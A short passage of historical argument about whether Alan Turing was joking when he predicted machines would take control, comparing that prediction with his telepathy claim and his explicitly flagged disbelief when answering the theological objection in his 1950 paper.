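The telepathy claim fails only the repetition test. Turing did not mention telepathy in the May 1951 broadcast, though he discussed several other objections there. If he meant his 1950 claim about it, then he could make a startling claim in earnest once and drop it. That he predicted machine control only once is therefore poor evidence that he was joking.

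In his answer to the paper's theological objection, Turing also told readers that he was arguing from something he did not believe. He began by saying, "I am unable to accept any part of this", and said he would still try to reply "in theological terms". He brought in the elephant's soul only after that. He gave no such notice before discussing telepathy or saying that machines would take control.
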